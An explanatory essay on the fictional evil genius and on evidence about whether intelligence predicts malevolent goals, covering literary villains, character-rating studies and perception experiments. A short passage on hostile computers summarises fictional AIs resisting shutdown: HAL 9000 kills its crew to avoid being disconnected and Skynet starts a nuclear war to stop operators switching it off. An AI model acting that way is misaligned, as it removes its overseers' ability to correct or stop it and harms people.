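# The evil genius in fiction and the evidence on whether intelligence predicts malevolent goals

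## What is an evil genius, and what would it take for intelligence to predict evil goals?

An evil genius is a character who uses exceptional intelligence for malevolent aims. The type is common in detective stories, spy films and comic books. One of the best-known examples is Professor Moriarty, the enemy of Sherlock Holmes. In *The Final Problem* (1893), Arthur Conan Doyle made him a mathematician who wrote a treatise on the binomial theorem at twenty-one, won a university chair because of it, and later organised half the crime in London while almost nobody knew his name. Holmes calls him "the Napoleon of crime" and says he has "a brain of the first order".

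Holmes also says that Moriarty inherited a criminal strain, which "instead of being modified" grew stronger and became "infinitely more dangerous" through his mental powers. Holmes assumes that a brilliant man can be wicked, and he thinks a clever criminal does more damage than a stupid one. He also seems to have expected a fine mind to tame a bad character, and reports that Moriarty's did the opposite. A reader can easily conclude that great intelligence generally tends to go with evil aims, but that belief needs different evidence from any of Holmes's claims.

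The phrase "evil genius" is much older than the character type, and at first it had nothing to do with intellect. To the Romans, a genius was a guardian spirit that could be good or bad, as Farnam Street's *A History of Genius* recounts in extracts from the historian Darrin McMahon. In Plutarch's *Life of Brutus*, a phantom enters Brutus's tent at night and says, in the English translation, "I am thy evil genius, Brutus". The article *Genius* in the 1797 Encyclopaedia Britannica still opens with "a good or evil spirit or daemon". The dictionary article *Lexical Investigations* dates the start of the change in meaning to the mid-1600s, when people began to say that a poet was a genius rather than that he had one. McMahon finds that the modern sense became common only in the eighteenth century. Descartes uses the older sense in *Meditations* (1641), where he supposes that "some evil genius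 not less powerful than deceitful" devotes itself to deceiving him, and asks which of his beliefs would survive. This deceiver is a demon rather than a gifted human being, although Descartes calls it "very cunning".

### Two meanings of intelligence

Psychologists usually use "intelligence" to mean the general mental ability that IQ tests estimate. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* gives the definition that most experts accept, "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. The tests use tasks such as defining words, doing arithmetic and completing patterns of shapes.

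An IQ score is a ranking. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces it back to dividing a child's mental age by their actual age, so that a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests compare each person with a larger group and fit the results to a bell curve with an average of 100. In the United States, the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores, is commonly 15. About 3% of Americans score above 130, according to *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1997). A study of 1,000 typical adults would therefore include around thirty such people, and quite possibly nobody of Moriarty's supposed rank, so IQ tests mostly provide evidence about ordinary differences between people.

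Ranking against other people makes little sense for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure, so they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their mathematical version, an agent faces a huge variety of environments that give rewards, and its intelligence is its expected total reward across all of them, with simpler environments counting for more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word similarly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

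Neither meaning of intelligence includes what the agent wants. A vocabulary test doesn't measure kindness, and in Legg and Hutter's sum the environment determines what counts as a reward. This omission is useful because if intelligence included compassion by definition, an evil genius would be impossible, and no evidence could bear on whether intelligence predicts evil goals.

### Goals, and three ways of doing harm

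A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom gives the example of filling in a tax return, which hardly anyone has an urge to do, but people do it because failing to would cause trouble and interfere with things they care about. One can usually find a person's final goals by asking "what for?" until they have no further answer. Someone sets an alarm to catch a train, catches the train to get to work, and works to keep the children fed. Most parents couldn't name a further purpose for feeding their children.

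Much of Moriarty's conduct is instrumental in this sense. His organisation pays for the bail and defence of agents who get caught. He threatens Holmes because Holmes is about to bring him to trial, and he says beforehand that extreme measures "would be a grief" to him. Doyle never explains what the crimes are ultimately for. Real cases have the same difficulty, since an observer sees only the theft or killing, which could serve many different final goals.

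The distinction helps separate three motives that people tend to lump together as "evil". Malevolence is wanting harm to others as a final goal. Shakespeare's Iago comes close to this. He resents losing the post of lieutenant to Cassio, but Othello gives him the post halfway through the play and he carries on until Othello is ruined. Selfishness is harming others for gain. Auric Goldfinger, in the 1964 James Bond film, plans to set off an atomic device inside Fort Knox because radioactive American gold would make his own gold more valuable. If he had an easier way to raise the price, he would have no reason to use the bomb. Indifference is not caring whether others are harmed. H. G. Wells's Doctor Moreau cuts up living animals to find out how far he can reshape them into people. Their agony doesn't help his research, and he disregards it.

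Characters can move between these. After Holmes breaks up the London gang, he expects Moriarty to devote all his energies to revenge. Moriarty, who until then had harmed people for gain, now wants Holmes dead.

The evidence on real people often captures only one of these motives, or mixes them. A criminal record shows that someone did harm but seldom why. Personality questionnaires come closer to measuring motive, and some of their items separate these motives well. For *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core*, Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023) gave 1,676 German-speaking adults questionnaires on sixteen unpleasant traits. In one item, respondents rate whether they would take a punch so that someone they disliked got two. Agreement suggests malevolence, since the respondent would be hurt and gain nothing except the other person's pain. "I'm perfectly willing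 to profit at the expense of others" is about selfishness, and "If things I do upset people, it's their problem not mine" is about indifference.

Researchers often combine such answers, however, most famously in the dark triad of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. Horsten and her colleagues use a broader "dark factor", a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others". This definition covers all three motives. *Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality are associated with higher COVID-19 vaccination refusal* explains that benefit includes rewarding feelings such as power or pleasure, so a sadist's enjoyment counts. A high scorer is unpleasant to deal with but may not want anybody to suffer.

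### Three claims about intelligence and evil

Holmes's explanation of Moriarty can be separated into three claims. The possibility claim is that an agent can be both brilliant and malevolent. The prediction claim is that intelligence makes malevolence either more likely or less likely. The harm claim is that intelligence makes a malevolent agent more harmful. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

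A single real example of an evil genius would prove the possibility claim for humans, but even a hundred would not show how common it is for high intelligence and evil goals to occur together. For agents in general, the claim rests on argument. The best-known argument is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. To refute the possibility claim, someone would have to show that sufficient intelligence forces an agent to have good goals.

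The claim that intelligence predicts evil goals is about how often the two occur together, so researchers have to test it on a sample that was not chosen for villainy. They have to measure intelligence and goals in the same people and count every combination, including brilliant people who harm no one and malevolent people who are not bright. A list of infamous masterminds omits nearly everyone needed for the comparison. The same applies to AI models, with performance on demanding tasks used in place of IQ. Holmes makes a stronger claim, that Moriarty's intellect *caused* his criminal strain to grow. Showing this would take much more evidence, because intelligence could predict evil goals without causing them if a third factor, such as upbringing, affected both intelligence and character.

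To test the harm claim, one would compare the damage done by agents with similar aims but different abilities. This claim is the most intuitive of the three, and it probably makes the prediction claim seem more plausible than it should. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a hundred is malevolent at every level of intelligence, and that a brilliant malevolent person does fifty times as much damage as a dull one. Intelligence would then not predict who is malevolent, yet the average damage from malevolence would be fifty times higher among brilliant people. It would be reasonable to worry more about a brilliant enemy than a dull one, even though a brilliant stranger would be no more likely than a dull one to be an enemy.

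### What a reliable predictor would have to do

Studies of the prediction claim usually report a correlation, written *r*, which is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together. At 1 they rise together along a straight line, at −1 one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 there is no linear relation. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large group of people take two different sets of mental tests, their general intelligence scores on one correlate highly with their scores on the other. Someone's score on the first set would therefore allow a good guess about their score on the second.

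If intelligence reliably predicted malevolence, knowing a person's intelligence would noticeably change one's estimate of their goals. The table shows how that estimate would change for someone with an IQ of 130, under the simplifying assumptions that malevolence follows a bell curve, as IQ does, and that the two have a straight-line relationship.

| Correlation between IQ and malevolence | Chance that this person is more malevolent than average | Chance that this person is among the most malevolent 1% |
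|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | 11% |

With a correlation of 0.1, learning that a stranger has an IQ of 130 should hardly change anyone's opinion of the stranger. A correlation of 0.5 would be worth knowing about. The word "noticeably" starts to apply somewhere between the two, and people could reasonably disagree about where. Negative correlations lower both chances, to 42% and about 0.6% at −0.1. The right-hand column also helps put alarming headlines in perspective. A rise from 1% to 1.6% is a 60% increase in risk, but more than 98 in 100 such people are still outside the worst group.

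A study with enough participants can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a correlation is 0.02 rather than zero, but a correlation that small is useless for judging anybody. A reliable predictor should also hold up when other researchers use different samples and tests. If the correlation is slightly positive in one study and slightly negative in the next, it provides little basis for a guess in either direction.

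A study could find a solid link between intelligence and "dark" personality that mainly reflects selfishness and disregard for others, and provides little evidence about malevolence in the strict sense. Horsten and colleagues tested how well thousands of smaller sets of traits could stand in for all sixteen. One set of three included neither the spitefulness scale nor the sadism scale, yet the common core they extracted from it still correlated at 0.94 with the core of the full set.

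A correlation can also miss a relationship that exists only at one end of the scale. Malevolence might be unrelated to IQ across the ordinary range but rise steeply among the most gifted, roughly as the character of Moriarty suggests. The overall correlation would still be close to zero because so few people are that intelligent. Ruling this out would take a study that deliberately recruited many exceptionally intelligent people.

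## How does fiction portray intelligent villains?

Most intelligent villains in popular fiction belong to one of four types. The mad scientist pursues a discovery further than a sane scientist would. The mastermind plans crimes or conquests that other people carry out. The cultured psychopath is knowledgeable about subjects such as wine and music, and kills for his own satisfaction. The hostile computer uses its superior intelligence against humans. These villains' goals vary widely, even within a type, and surprisingly few of them simply want others to suffer.

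### Scholars who go too far

The mad scientist descends from Faust, the German scholar who sells his soul to the devil. An anonymous book printed in Frankfurt in 1587 spread the legend, and Christopher Marlowe soon adapted it into the play *Doctor Faustus*. Marlowe's Faustus has mastered logic, medicine, law and theology, but none of them satisfies him. He turns to magic because it promises "a world of profit and delight, of power, of honour, of omnipotence". He trades his soul for twenty-four years of a demon's service and wastes much of that time on pranks and small favours, such as boxing the Pope's ear and getting out-of-season grapes for a duchess. His learning leads him into the bargain, which mainly harms Faustus himself.

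Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) moved the story from magic to the laboratory. Victor Frankenstein, a gifted student of chemistry, wants glory and hopes to free people from disease. He brings a creature to life, is horrified by how it looks and runs away. His intelligence lets him make the creature, but the deaths that follow result more from his abandoning it. The creature is also clever. It learns to speak by watching a family through a gap in a wall, and later reads *Paradise Lost*. When it approaches the family, they drive it off. It later kills Victor's brother, his closest friend and his bride, and by the end it wants Victor to suffer. It says, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," blaming the change on rejection rather than on its intellect.

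Later fictional scientists, such as Griffin in H. G. Wells's *The Invisible Man* (1897), are harder to excuse. Griffin discovers how to make himself invisible, steals to support his research and eventually plans a "Reign of Terror" over the country. Invisibility gives him the means to pursue this plan, but Wells makes him callous well before his research succeeds.

Roslynn Haynes (1994) traced portrayals of scientists through several centuries of literature in *From Faust to Strangelove*. The sinister alchemist is one recurring type. Other scientists are foolish, like the man in *Gulliver's Travels* who tries to extract sunbeams from cucumbers. Some have given up human feeling for their research, and some have lost control of what they made. Haynes also found adventurers and idealists whom the reader is supposed to admire.

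Andrew Tudor's *Monsters and Mad Scientists* (1989) surveyed 990 horror films shown in Britain between 1931 and 1984. Mad scientists or their creations were the villains in about 30% of them, while scientists were the heroes in about 11%. Horror films need something frightening, so this count is weak evidence of how comedies or war films portray scientists. *Of Power Maniacs and Unethical Geniuses* (2003), by Peter Weingart, Claudia Muhl and Petra Pansegrau, looked beyond horror and analyzed 222 films featuring science. The most alarming scientists in these films interfere with the human body and tend to work in secret, away from universities and colleagues, so the danger comes as much from unsupervised ambition as from intelligence.

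### Masterminds

A mastermind needs his intelligence to organise people. Moriarty is the model, although Doyle shows very little of his thinking directly. In *The Final Problem*, most of the evidence for his intelligence is Holmes's word that he has met "my intellectual equal". The reader can follow only one contest between them, a railway chase. Moriarty hires a special train to catch Holmes and Watson after they leave London, but Holmes has expected this, and the two get off at Canterbury and hide behind some luggage while the special passes. In the later novel *The Valley of Fear*, Moriarty's criminal organisation looks like a business. Holmes reports that Moriarty pays his chief of staff £6,000 a year, more than the Prime Minister earned.

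Sax Rohmer's Dr. Fu Manchu, who first appeared in magazine stories in 1912, works for a secret movement that aims at Chinese domination of the world. He murders officials who know too much about it, drawing on his learning for weapons such as rare poisons, fungi and venomous animals. Rohmer also made his intellect part of a racial stereotype. The hero introduces him as "the yellow peril incarnate in one man", a reference to the supposed threat that East Asian peoples posed to the West. Unlike Moriarty's brilliance, which doesn't reflect on other English professors, Fu Manchu's is supposed to reveal something about the Chinese. This makes prejudice seem prudent, because any sign of ability in the feared group becomes further evidence of danger. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the 1932 film *The Mask of Fu Manchu*, but the type survived. Ian Fleming's Dr. No, a half-Chinese scientist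 with a secret island base, owes a good deal to Fu Manchu.

Lex Luthor, Superman's best-known enemy, combines the mastermind with the mad scientist. When he first appears, in *Action Comics* in 1940, he secretly pushes two countries into war so that he can become master of the world. He describes himself as "an ordinary man—but with the brain of a super-genius", and only his intelligence makes him a threat to an opponent who can lift cars. He has been brilliant for more than eighty years, but his final goals have changed with the author. In a 1960 story, he hates Superman over a laboratory accident in which he lost his hair and, worse, his greatest discovery. In the 1978 film, he is a property speculator who buys cheap desert and then tries to sink the California coast with a missile, so that his land will be on the new shoreline. From 1986 the comics made him a tycoon who can't bear being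 the second most important man in Metropolis.

Most Bond villains resemble the speculator. Ernst Stavro Blofeld's organisation, in *Thunderball*, steals two atomic bombs and demands £100 million for their return. Elliot Carver, the media owner in *Tomorrow Never Dies* (1997), tries to start a war between Britain and China to get broadcasting rights in China. Neither has anything against the people he is prepared to kill. Hugo Drax, in the 1979 film of *Moonraker*, has a worse plan, which is to poison everyone on Earth and repopulate it with couples he has chosen for their physical perfection. Even he sees the killing as a way to make room for them. In all these plots, intelligence lets one rich man threaten whole countries and gives Bond a scheme to uncover.

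### The cultured psychopath

Hannibal Lecter needs no larger scheme, because he enjoys cruelty itself. Thomas Harris introduced him in the novel *Red Dragon* (1981), and *The Silence of the Lambs*, a 1988 novel and 1991 film, made him famous. Lecter is a psychiatrist who murdered several people and ate parts of them. In *The Silence of the Lambs*, he spends most of the story in a cell, helping the trainee FBI agent Clarice Starling find another killer. He works out her background from her accent, her bag and her cheap shoes, and later escapes by planning further ahead than his guards. He is particularly hard on rude people. He is the closest of the characters discussed so far to malevolence in the strict sense, since nobody could stop him by offering an easier way to get what he wants.

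Bothered by Lecter's influence, the psychiatrists Samuel Leistedt and Paul Linkowski started from 400 films made between 1915 and 2010 for *Psychopathy and the Cinema* (2014). They selected 126 psychopathic characters, 105 of them male, whose portrayals seemed realistic enough to assess. Forensic psychiatrists and film critics then classified the characters, sometimes giving one character more than one label. The most common subtype was the secondary psychopath, whose callousness has developed in response to harsh experiences. It covered 51% of the men and 71% of the women. The next most common subtype among the men was "prototypical" (34%), with the classic features at full strength, and among the women it was "manipulative" (48%), relying on deceit.

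None of these subtypes is defined by a high IQ. Leistedt and Linkowski discuss brilliance separately, as a trait of the "elite" psychopath popularized by film-makers, who is highly intelligent, cultured, vain, always in control and implausibly good at killing. They thought real psychopaths rarely combine such traits. Because they chose their 126 characters for realism, their sample can't show how common the Lecter type is on screen, but it includes plenty of convincing psychopaths who aren't geniuses.

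### Hostile computers

The computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL plays chess, makes conversation and learns by reading lips that two of the astronauts are thinking of disconnecting it. It kills four of the five people on board and politely tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the story with Stanley Kubrick, later explained that HAL broke down because it had been ordered both to report accurately to the crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them. HAL kills the astronauts because they are in the way of a mission it has orders to finish, and it shows no sign of wanting them to suffer.

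Brainiac, another enemy of Superman, began in 1958 as a green-skinned alien who shrank cities and kept them in bottles. He planned to use them to repopulate his home planet, where a plague had killed everyone. The comics did not reveal that he was a machine until 1964. In many later versions, he collects knowledge and destroys worlds once he has recorded them. His intelligence stays far above human level, but this later goal is less sympathetic than his original one.

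Skynet, the military network in *The Terminator* (1984), comes closest to the idea that intelligence itself produces evil. A soldier from the future says that it "got smart", saw all people as a threat and decided on extermination in a microsecond. The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), explains this decision as self-defence. Skynet's operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. The sequel also has a killer robot of the same model as the first film's villain, with the same strength and skills, but this one protects the boy Skynet wants dead because human rebels have captured and reprogrammed it.

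### Clever heroes and stupid villains

Fictional heroes can be highly intelligent too. Holmes is at least as intelligent as Moriarty, and he tells Watson before a burglary they commit together that he "would have made a highly efficient criminal". Mr Spock, the science officer in *Star Trek*, reasons better than almost anyone on his ship and is among the most honourable people on it. Hermione Granger is the best student in her year in the *Harry Potter* books and saves her friends' lives several times. Audiences don't seem to find these characters hard to believe in, and few would expect Hermione to become wicked by learning more.

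Stupid villains are at least as old as clever ones. In the *Odyssey*, the one-eyed giant Polyphemus traps Odysseus and his crew in a cave and starts eating them. Odysseus says that his name is Nobody, gets the giant drunk and blinds him. When Polyphemus shouts that Nobody is hurting him, his neighbours go home. Disney's Gaston, in *Beauty and the Beast* (1991), is puzzled by a book without pictures but still raises a mob to kill the Beast. Joffrey, the boy king in *Game of Thrones*, enjoys hurting people and has poor judgement. He has a popular nobleman beheaded against his advisers' wishes, which makes a civil war much harder to stop. His example suggests that a malevolent person with power doesn't need to be clever to do great damage.

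In 1954 the sociologist Orrin Klapp sorted common American epithets into heroes, villains and fools, and few of the villains suggest great intelligence. *Archetypometrics* (Dodds, 2025) reproduces his list. The villains include the bully, the liar, the cheat, the traitor and the dictator, with Fu Manchu as one of the few exceptions. "Smart operator" is among the heroes and "simpleton" among the fools.

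### What the ratings of 2,000 characters show

Researchers at the University of Vermont have analysed 2,000 characters from 341 stories, a sample much closer to a cross-section than these hand-picked examples. Each character is rated on 464 traits. The ratings come from the Open-Source Psychometrics Project, a website where people take a quiz to find out which fictional character they resemble and can then rate characters themselves. Every trait is a pair of opposites, such as kind and cruel or low IQ and high IQ, and *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (Zhang, Prama and colleagues, 2026) describes the scale between them as having 101 points. "High IQ" here means that raters think a character is intelligent.

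*Archetypes and gender in fiction* (Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reports just over 72 million ratings. That averages about 36,000 per character, or 78 for each character on each trait. Coverage is uneven, and the least-rated character has only about eight ratings per trait.

In *Archetypometrics, a Pragmateia*, Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues put the average ratings of 2,000 characters on 464 traits in a grid and applied singular value decomposition, a standard method for summarising large tables. The method first finds the weighted mix of traits that captures as much of the variation in the ratings as possible. Each later step finds the mix that captures the most of what is left, at right angles to the dimensions already found. The researchers found six main dimensions, which together account for 74.6% of the variation.

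The researchers named each dimension based on the traits that contribute most to it. The first two are the important ones here. The table combines the shares of variation that Beauregard and colleagues report with the rankings in a later paper, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Ousiometrics*.

| | First dimension: fool to hero | Second dimension: angel to demon |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation | 24.4% | 20.4% |
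| Five leading traits | diligent, persistent, motivated, driven, competent | naughty, vengeful, arrogant, poisonous, harsh |
| Traits most relevant to the evil genius | high IQ (6th), resourceful (8th), perceptive (9th) | psychopath (9th), cruel (10th), selfish (12th) |

In audience ratings of characters from popular stories, intelligence groups with hard work and competence. Cruelty, selfishness and psychopathy group together on a separate dimension, and high IQ isn't among the fifteen leading traits at either end of it. Audiences therefore generally associate cleverness with competence more than with cruelty.

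The researchers use "hero" as a label for the capable end of the first dimension, so a thoroughly evil character can score high on it. Dodds uses the name "Tyrant" for characters who combine the hero, the demon and the traditionalist (the predictable end of the third dimension). Dodds and colleagues call the region halfway between hero and demon "Dominators", and an evil genius would fit well there. The analysis therefore allows for characters like Moriarty, as well as clever kind characters, dull cruel ones and harmless fools.

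Dodds and colleagues found that the scale from villainous to heroic runs diagonally across two dimensions, from dangerous and weak at the villainous end to safe and capable at the heroic end. On these dimensions, characters who seem more villainous to raters also tend to seem less capable. High IQ lies at the capable end, so characters rated as more intelligent may also be rated as slightly more heroic. Part of this may be a halo effect, in which fans who love a character give high marks for everything.

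The two dimensions are independent because the method makes all dimensions independent, whatever people think about clever characters. The positions of particular traits are informative, but they give only a ranking. A trait that contributes strongly to the first dimension can also contribute to the second.

The published rankings don't include the direct correlation between rated IQ and rated kindness or villainy, so they are much better evidence against a strong link than against a weak one. As a hypothetical example, suppose rated IQ correlates at 0.8 with the first dimension and 0.1 with the second, while rated cruelty correlates at −0.1 with the first and 0.8 with the second. These two dimensions then contribute 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0 to the correlation between IQ and cruelty. If IQ's correlation with the second dimension were 0.4 instead, they would contribute 0.24. Clever characters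 would then have a modest tendency to seem cruel, but high IQ might still not appear in the list of leading traits.

The choice of scales also affects the results. One of the 464 scales runs from "cunning" to "honorable", so a rater can't give a character such as Odysseus full marks for both. Scales that sound nearly identical can also rank far apart. In Dodds's ranking of traits by overall importance, the scale from high to low IQ is 12th and the one from dunce to genius is 153rd. The sixth dimension, which runs from brute to geek, partly reflects bookish cleverness and has "intellectual" at the geek end, but it accounts for only 3.8% of the variation.

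The results also depend on who rated the characters and which stories were included. The raters are volunteers who enjoy personality quizzes, and they probably know the popular characters best. Beauregard and colleagues describe the material as modern, Western and often English-language film and television. The list includes *Sherlock*, *Harry Potter*, *The Silence of the Lambs* and *Terminator 2*, but not *Frankenstein*, *2001* or the original *Star Trek*. Genre matters too. The six friends in the sitcom *Friends* include a palaeontologist with a doctorate and an actor who is often slow to get a joke, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the angel–demon dimension almost disappears among them, because all six are sympathetic. A collection with more comedies would have more clever, harmless characters than a collection of horror films.

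The ratings may also help explain why nearly all the villains in the hand-picked examples are men or machines with men's voices. Beauregard and colleagues found that male characters lean slightly towards the demon end and female characters towards the angel end. Among both male and female characters, raters also tend to see those closer to either the hero or the demon end as more masculine. The evil genius combines those two ends, so audiences may find the role easier to recognise in a man. That is a fact about storytelling conventions. Likewise, even a strong correlation between brilliance and cruelty in these ratings would only have described the characters that writers invent and how fans see them.

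## Why do stories make their villains clever, and what do audiences conclude?

A thriller needs a villain who is still dangerous in the last chapter, and a clever one is harder to get rid of. *Evil in Narrative Fiction* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that readers put up with Kant when he is dull because he has important things to say, but they close a dull novel, so fiction has to hold its readers before it can tell them anything true. *The Cognitive Foundations of Fictional Stories* similarly argues that authors mainly want to catch attention, so audiences' tastes limit which stories get told.

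Intelligence is a convenient way for a writer to keep a threat going, though teeth are enough for the shark in *Jaws* and numbers are enough for zombies. A villain can use intelligence from a prison cell and hide it from other characters, and every scheme gives the hero something to discover. In *Die Hard* (1988), Hans Gruber's gang seizes an office tower and poses as terrorists to cover a robbery. The last lock on the vault will open only if the building loses power, and Gruber is counting on the FBI to cut it, as its procedure for sieges requires. When the FBI does, it opens the vault for him. If Gruber had to rely on strength, the film would be short, because John McClane, the policeman loose in the building, would probably beat him in a fistfight in a minute or two.

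A clever villain also makes the hero look better. Dau (2023), in *Sympathy for the Devil*, notes that villains' plots drive the action and highlight the hero's virtue, and the science journalist David Robson (2016), in *Heroes and villains*, counts Holmes and Moriarty among the pairs that drama depends on. Doyle invented Moriarty for the story in which he meant to kill Holmes off, and an ordinary burglar could hardly have killed a detective who had outwitted everyone else. A writer can make a villain brilliant for all these reasons without believing that brilliant people tend to be wicked.

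### Villains as cheats

*Can evolutionary psychology explain why we love to hate evil villains?* (Robson, 2015) summarises a theory by Jens Kjeldgaard-Christiansen of Aarhus University about why audiences respond so strongly to villains. In his theory, early humans lived in small groups that depended on everyone contributing, so they needed to spot people who took a lot and gave little. They relied on a gut sense of how much each person would sacrifice for the others, which psychologists call a welfare trade-off ratio. Someone with a very low ratio provokes anger, fear and disgust, sometimes strongly enough that killing them seems justified. Fictional villains provoke the same reactions. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen expects the most memorable villains to be extremely selfish, come from outside the group, look repulsive and have motives that the author leaves partly unexplained, since an audience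 that understood those motives might start to sympathise.

None of these traits is intelligence, and one of his examples, Leatherface, the roaring killer from *The Texas Chain Saw Massacre*, is no planner. Villainy is linked to intelligence through deceit. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen told ScienceNordic, in *Super villains help prevent evil in the world*, that groups break down if "anti-social individualists and schemers" undermine them, so people need to be able to recognise such characters. A schemer is harder to recognise than an open bully because he seems to cooperate while he cheats, and keeping that up takes some intelligence. Prince Hans in Disney's *Frozen* (2013) charms a princess for most of the film before he admits that he only wants the throne. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's *Disney's Shifting Visions of Villainy from the 1990s to the 2010s* describes this as the recent pattern, in which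 villains look and sound more like sympathetic characters and the films usually expose them late.

The cheat in this theory is selfish rather than malevolent. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen puts sadists in a worse category and thinks the evil laugh exists to identify them, as Robson (2018) explains in *There's a fascinating psychological story behind why your favourite film baddies*. A real laugh is hard to fake, so when Jafar cackles after banishing Aladdin, even a small child can tell that he enjoys it. The same laugh would spoil a subtler story because viewers would stop looking for other motives.

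The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen describes the 2015 article as "a theoretical foundation, not a study". Robson suggested testing the theory by having people read an extract from *Hannibal* and then play games that reward cooperation, to see whether they played more fairly. *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality in children's movies* offers some support from films, in which heroes show compassion and fairness and villains do not, but almost any theory of villains would predict that.

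### How choosing characters creates a false pattern

If writers prefer clever villains, fiction will contain many of them even if intelligence and malevolence are unrelated in life. An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 are malevolent, and that one person in ten is brilliant, among the malevolent and everyone else alike. Authors put half of the brilliant malevolent people into stories but only 5% of the other malevolent ones. They also mildly prefer brilliance in their decent characters.

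| | In the population | Share that authors choose | In the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant and malevolent | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Malevolent but not brilliant | 90 | 5% | 4.5 |
| Brilliant but not malevolent | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Neither | 810 | 5% | 40.5 |

The stories have 9.5 villains, and 5 of them (53%) are brilliant, compared with 10% of malevolent people in the population. Someone who learned about the world only from these stories would also wrongly conclude that intelligence predicts malevolence. In the stories, 5 of the 14 brilliant characters (36%) are malevolent, compared with 4.5 of the 45 others (10%). In the population, 10% of each group is malevolent.

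Authors' preference for clever villains can even hide a negative relationship between intelligence and malevolence. Suppose that only 5 of the 100 malevolent people were brilliant, so that brilliance made malevolence less likely. If authors still turned half of the brilliant ones and 5% of the others into villains, they would write 2.5 brilliant villains and 4.75 others, and about a third of villains would still be brilliant. Nobody can infer how common brilliance is among malevolent people from how common it is among fictional villains without knowing how strongly authors prefer clever ones.

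The false pattern would vanish if authors also chose half of the brilliant decent people. The stories would then have 45 of them, and 5 of the 50 brilliant characters would be malevolent, which is 10% again. Real authors do like clever heroes, which may partly explain why the audience ratings of 2,000 characters group high IQ with competence rather than with cruelty. A person who remembers the villains better than the heroes could still get the wrong impression.

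Something similar may have happened with the "mad genius". Dietrich (2014), in *The mythconception of the mad genius*, points out how quickly van Gogh brings to mind a list of other tormented artists and thinkers. People rarely think of sane geniuses or troubled people of ordinary talent. Dietrich connects belief in the mad genius with neglect of base rates and with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

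### What people make of a clever wrongdoer

Audiences may not draw the wrong conclusion from clever villains. In *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016) ran a series of experiments on how a person's morality affects the way others see their competence, including their intelligence, capability and skill. They proposed that people use someone's morality to judge what that person is likely to want, and competence to judge whether they are likely to get it. People should therefore welcome competence much less in a bad person than in a good one.

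The table gives the results for competence as differences in standard deviations. The first two rows aren't strictly comparable, because each student in the first judged every combination, while each participant in the second judged only one.

| Participants | Task | Effect of competence in a moral person | Effect in an immoral person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 students | Rate people described by two traits, such as "dishonest" and "intelligent" | 1.88 better | 1.20 better |
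| 640 adults online | Rate characters in five short scenarios | 1.63 better | 0.14 better |
| 113 students | Say which trait they would prefer the person to have | Prefer competent | Prefer incompetent |
| 225 adults online | Predict how their impression of "Mike" would change | Better | Slightly better if Mike is mildly immoral, slightly worse if he is very immoral |
| 250 adults online | Same, for a very moral or very immoral person | Better | No clear change |

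People don't want a bad person to be good at things, but it is much less clear that competence makes a bad person look worse. In the first two experiments, it made bad people look better. The one negative effect on impressions, for the very immoral Mike, was small (0.21) and could easily be due to chance. Oddly, participants also expected to think less of Mike if they learned that he was incompetent. An earlier Polish experiment found that competent wrongdoers made a worse impression than incompetent ones, but Landy and colleagues note that its descriptions also revealed whether the person had succeeded, so readers may have been reacting to the damage.

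In the scenario experiment, participants rated how likely each character was to achieve their goal, and competence raised that rating by nearly three points on a nine-point scale. Expecting competent people to succeed is a sensible belief about the harm claim. Since the researchers told participants whether each person was moral, these experiments couldn't show whether people expect intelligent people to be immoral.

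Their preliminary studies come closer to that question. In the larger one, 507 people each thought of six people they knew, including someone they liked, someone they disliked and a parent, and rated them on eighteen traits. Ratings of morality and competence had an average correlation of 0.53, and a second sample of 414 people gave 0.56. This suggests that people see their more capable acquaintances as more moral. Some of the correlation is probably a halo effect, since the same person gave both ratings, but a general suspicion of clever people would produce the opposite pattern.

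People are less generous when they judge "the gifted" as a group. In *The Mad Genius Stereotype*, Baudson (2016) asked 1,029 German adults, representative of the population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and region, to rate five statements from 1 (do not agree at all) to 5 (absolutely agree). On average, they leaned towards agreeing that gifted people have higher intellectual potential (3.94), are more likely to have emotional issues (3.60) and are more difficult in social interactions (3.56). Baudson then used latent class analysis to sort respondents by their pattern of answers and found two groups. Both thought the gifted were able, but the larger group, about two thirds of respondents, also thought them emotionally and socially troubled. Knowing a gifted person was not detectably related to which group a respondent was in.

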